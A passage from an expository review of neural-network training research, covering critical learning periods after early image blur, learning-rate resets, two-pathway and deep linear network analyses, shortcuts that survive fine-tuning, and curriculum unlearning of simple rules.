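If the network never learned to encode a feature, the last layer cannot use it. Experiments on *critical periods* test whether a disturbance early in training can keep a network from learning a feature, and whether later training can fix this. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) blurred CIFAR-10 photographs by shrinking them from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again. They trained a CNN on the blurred photographs for a varying number of epochs, then on clear ones for 160 more. They trained a comparison network for 160 epochs on clear photographs only.

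If the training images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, final accuracy was much lower, with up to three times as many errors. Achille and colleagues also moved a 40-epoch period of blur to different points in training. Blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and did little or no harm when it began much later.

Networks recovered quickly from an early training phase with upside-down photographs or scrambled labels. Replacing every photograph with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blur did. Achille and colleagues argue that a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, whereas it learns from blurred photographs that they contain no fine detail.

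By one estimate, the outputs depended most on the middle layers' weights when the network was trained on clear photographs, and most on the top layer's when it was trained on blurred ones. This balance could still shift if the blur ended early, but it hardly changed after a long blurred phase.

A shrinking learning rate could make this damage look more permanent than it is. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch. By the time the network switched to clear images after 100 epochs on blurred ones, the rate would have fallen to about 0.005, a twentieth of its starting value. When Pawlak reset the rate to 0.1 at the end of the blurred phase, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared.

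Achille and colleagues had argued against this explanation because they found a critical period even when the learning rate was constant. But a constant rate can be too small throughout training. In Pawlak's experiments, recovery improved as the learning rate after the blur increased. At least for blur on CIFAR-10, later training can repair most of the damage if it changes the weights enough.

The reset may work less well when only some classes are blurred early in training. Networks trained this way later confused the classes that had been blurred with the others, but did not confuse the always-clear classes with one another. This setup is closer to shortcut learning because blur itself was a clue to the class during the first phase.

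Researchers also lack a general rule for when a critical period ends. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) points out that earlier work placed these periods early in training but did not identify the epoch, and it proposes a way to do so during training.

### When one input takes over

A two-pathway network built by Kleinman and colleagues shows what can happen inside a network whose accuracy drops only a little. They split each CIFAR-10 photograph into left and right halves and passed each half through its own early layers. The network then added the two sets of outputs and processed the sum. They first trained the network with the right half blurred for a varying number of epochs, then with both halves clear for another 180.

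To find out which half each unit responded to, the researchers held the right half fixed and measured how much the unit's output varied as they changed the left. They then did the reverse and computed

relative source variance = (variance from left − variance from right) / (variance from left + variance from right)

A unit that responds only to the left half scores 1, one that responds only to the right scores −1, and one that responds equally to both scores 0. After normal training, most units scored near 0. After a long enough blurred phase, they responded almost entirely to the half that had always been clear, and the 180 normal epochs that followed did not reverse this. Accuracy fell less sharply, because one half of a photograph is often enough to identify the object.

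The damage was greater in a task that required both inputs. Kleinman and colleagues trained a transformer to recognise actions from two frames of a video, which together show movement. For part of training, they paired frames from unrelated videos and used the label of one of the two videos, chosen at random. When they did this early in training, final accuracy fell by up to 20%.

The network was much more resistant to the same disturbance when it was first trained to fill in hidden patches of both frames and then fine-tuned on the action labels. One frame often helps to reconstruct missing parts of the other, so the network does better at this task when it combines them. The task also uses no labels, so it avoids the problem that half of the labels in the disturbed phase did not apply to a given frame.

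Greater depth made the harm worse in the two-pathway networks. A simpler model helps to explain why. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, analysed two pathways, A and B, without nonlinear functions. If all the weights for one component in a pathway have the same size q, they grow according to

τ dq/dt = q^(D−1) (s − k_A − k_B)

where D is the number of layers, s is the component's full strength, and k_A and k_B are the amounts the pathways have learned. If A's weights are twice the size of B's, they grow twice as fast with two layers and eight times as fast with four. An early advantage therefore counts for more in a deeper network.

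Growth stops when k_A and k_B add up to s, no matter which pathway did the learning. In a simulation with four layers per pathway, blocking B for the first 150 epochs left A to learn every component. Blocking B for 150 epochs near the end of training made almost no difference.

After a disturbance early in training, a deep linear network as a whole still reaches the right answer, because one pathway supplies what the other does not. However, the work can remain unevenly divided between the pathways.

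Pathway B could still learn after being blocked. In another simulation, the researchers blocked B for 200 epochs and permanently prevented A from learning one component. Once B was unblocked, it learned exactly that component. In the earlier simulation, B had learned nothing because A had left no error for it to correct, much as an easy cue can leave a classifier too little error to learn the intended feature.

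### Must a hard feature come early?

Early blur can have lasting effects, but Park and colleagues' networks lost most of the benefit of early random textures after one epoch of reliable ones. One possible explanation for both results is that a network can learn an easy cue at any time but needs a signal for a harder feature early in training. The texture overlays would be the easy cue, and the movement between video frames a harder feature.

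The blur experiment fits this hypothesis poorly. Blur removes much of an object's natural texture, so if texture were easy to learn at any time, the networks should have recovered once the photographs became clear. Perhaps they did begin to use fine detail, as Jang and Tong's object networks did, but didn't learn to use it well. Pawlak's results are also evidence against a strict need for early signal, because a higher learning rate largely reversed the effect of the blur.

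Both sets of results may have a simpler explanation that needs no special rule about early training or difficult features. Gradient training makes large changes when they quickly reduce the current loss. In Park and colleagues' later phase, texture always matched the correct answer, so relying on it reduced the loss at once. The two-pathway network already performed well using the clear half, so learning to use the other half could reduce the loss only slightly.

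The two kinds of experiment also measured different things. Conflict accuracy measures which cue a network uses, so the collapse to 4.7% does not prove that the network stopped encoding the objects. Fitting a probe to the network's outputs on images with random textures would help settle this. If the probe could still identify the objects, retraining the last layer might restore much of the benefit.

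The hypothesis makes two claims that researchers could test separately. To test the claim about hard features, they could train one group of networks first on textures with the objects hidden, then on visible objects with random textures. A second group would see the objects from the start. Both groups would need the same number of object images and an equally high learning rate at the start of the later phase. If both ended with the same conflict accuracy and equally readable object information, early signal would not be necessary for learning hard features.

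The claim about easy cues would be false if a network that already recognised nearly every object failed to adopt a new texture that always matched the label. Gradient starvation could cause this. Researchers should also vary how hard the intended feature is to learn, measuring that difficulty in separate networks trained without a competing cue. The hypothesis predicts that starting to learn the intended feature late does more lasting harm when the feature is harder.

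### Shortcuts that survive fine-tuning

Later training can also fail to remove a shortcut that the network already has. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. They then fine-tuned it on other collections, either changing only the last layer or changing all the weights. To measure what remained of the shortcut, they added the square to test images that the network had classified correctly and counted how many it now got wrong:

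| Square in the fine-tuning images | Only the last layer changes | All weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Shortcut persists | Shortcut persists, but is weaker |
| Equally common in every class | Shortcut partly persists | Shortcut disappears |

Training on clean images, or on images with a striped texture erased, can leave the shortcut in place because the weights that respond to the missing cue get no signal and so barely change.

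The bottom left cell may seem to conflict with Kirichenko and colleagues' success at retraining the last layer on balanced data. A likely explanation is that the square affected some of the same outputs that the new task needed, so no weighting could keep the useful information while completely ignoring the square. Last-layer retraining works best when the network's outputs keep the two cues fairly separate.

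Natural cues gave similar results. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell dogs from cats on photographs in which people appeared with every dog but no cat. After fine-tuning on photographs without people, the network was still more likely to answer "dog" when a person was present, even when fine-tuning could change all its weights. In another test, a network that had learned to associate men with old faces kept the association after its last layer was retrained on equal numbers of young and old men and women.

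Researchers also found shortcuts that nobody planted. Standard ImageNet networks associate a yellow circle with tennis balls and a chain pattern with fences. After these networks were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which has neither class, adding the patterns to photographs still skewed the networks' predictions. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 did not show this effect.

Wang and Russakovsky found that modest changes to the fine-tuning images can correct inherited biases. That finding is compatible with these results, since adding random squares is one such change.

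### Unlearning a simple rule

Rubruck and colleagues' bug-sorting study gives more reason for hope. People and networks handled exceptions to a simple rule best when they began with a single feature that was enough to sort the bugs, then met the exceptions gradually. The researchers call this "curriculum unlearning". They propose that early success with the simple rule makes a network compress its hidden layer, so that the layer barely represents the other features, and that a growing share of exceptions reverses the compression.

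The participation ratio measures compression by roughly counting the independent directions in which the hidden layer's responses vary. It is 1 if all the variation lies along a single line and 3 if the variation is spread evenly over three directions. Networks trained with exceptions introduced gradually ended with an average ratio of 2.37, compared with 2.27 for those trained on the constant mixture. The difference is small, but across all 207 networks the ratio had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy on the exceptions.

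The second experiment provided a stronger test. Its networks began with either a one-feature task, which left them with a participation ratio of 1.09, or a two-feature task, which left them with a ratio of 2.93. Gradually introducing exceptions in the next task improved accuracy on them by 5.1 points in the first group and 1.8 points in the second.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with the hidden layer frozen at its random starting weights, so only the last layer could learn. Gradual exceptions now helped both groups by about 11 points. The last layer still carried over what it had learned in the first task, so that carryover alone could not explain the difference between the groups. The extra benefit after the one-feature task depended on how that task had changed the hidden layer.

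People showed a similar pattern. After learning the one-feature task, 42% of those trained on a constant mixture had mastered the rule and its exceptions by the end of training, compared with 79% of those who met the exceptions gradually. After the two-feature task, the figures were 51% and 73%. Rubruck and colleagues could not observe compression in people directly, so they measured it indirectly through reaction times. People whose responses slowed mainly when the relevant feature changed, which suggests they were ignoring the others, gained more from meeting the exceptions gradually.
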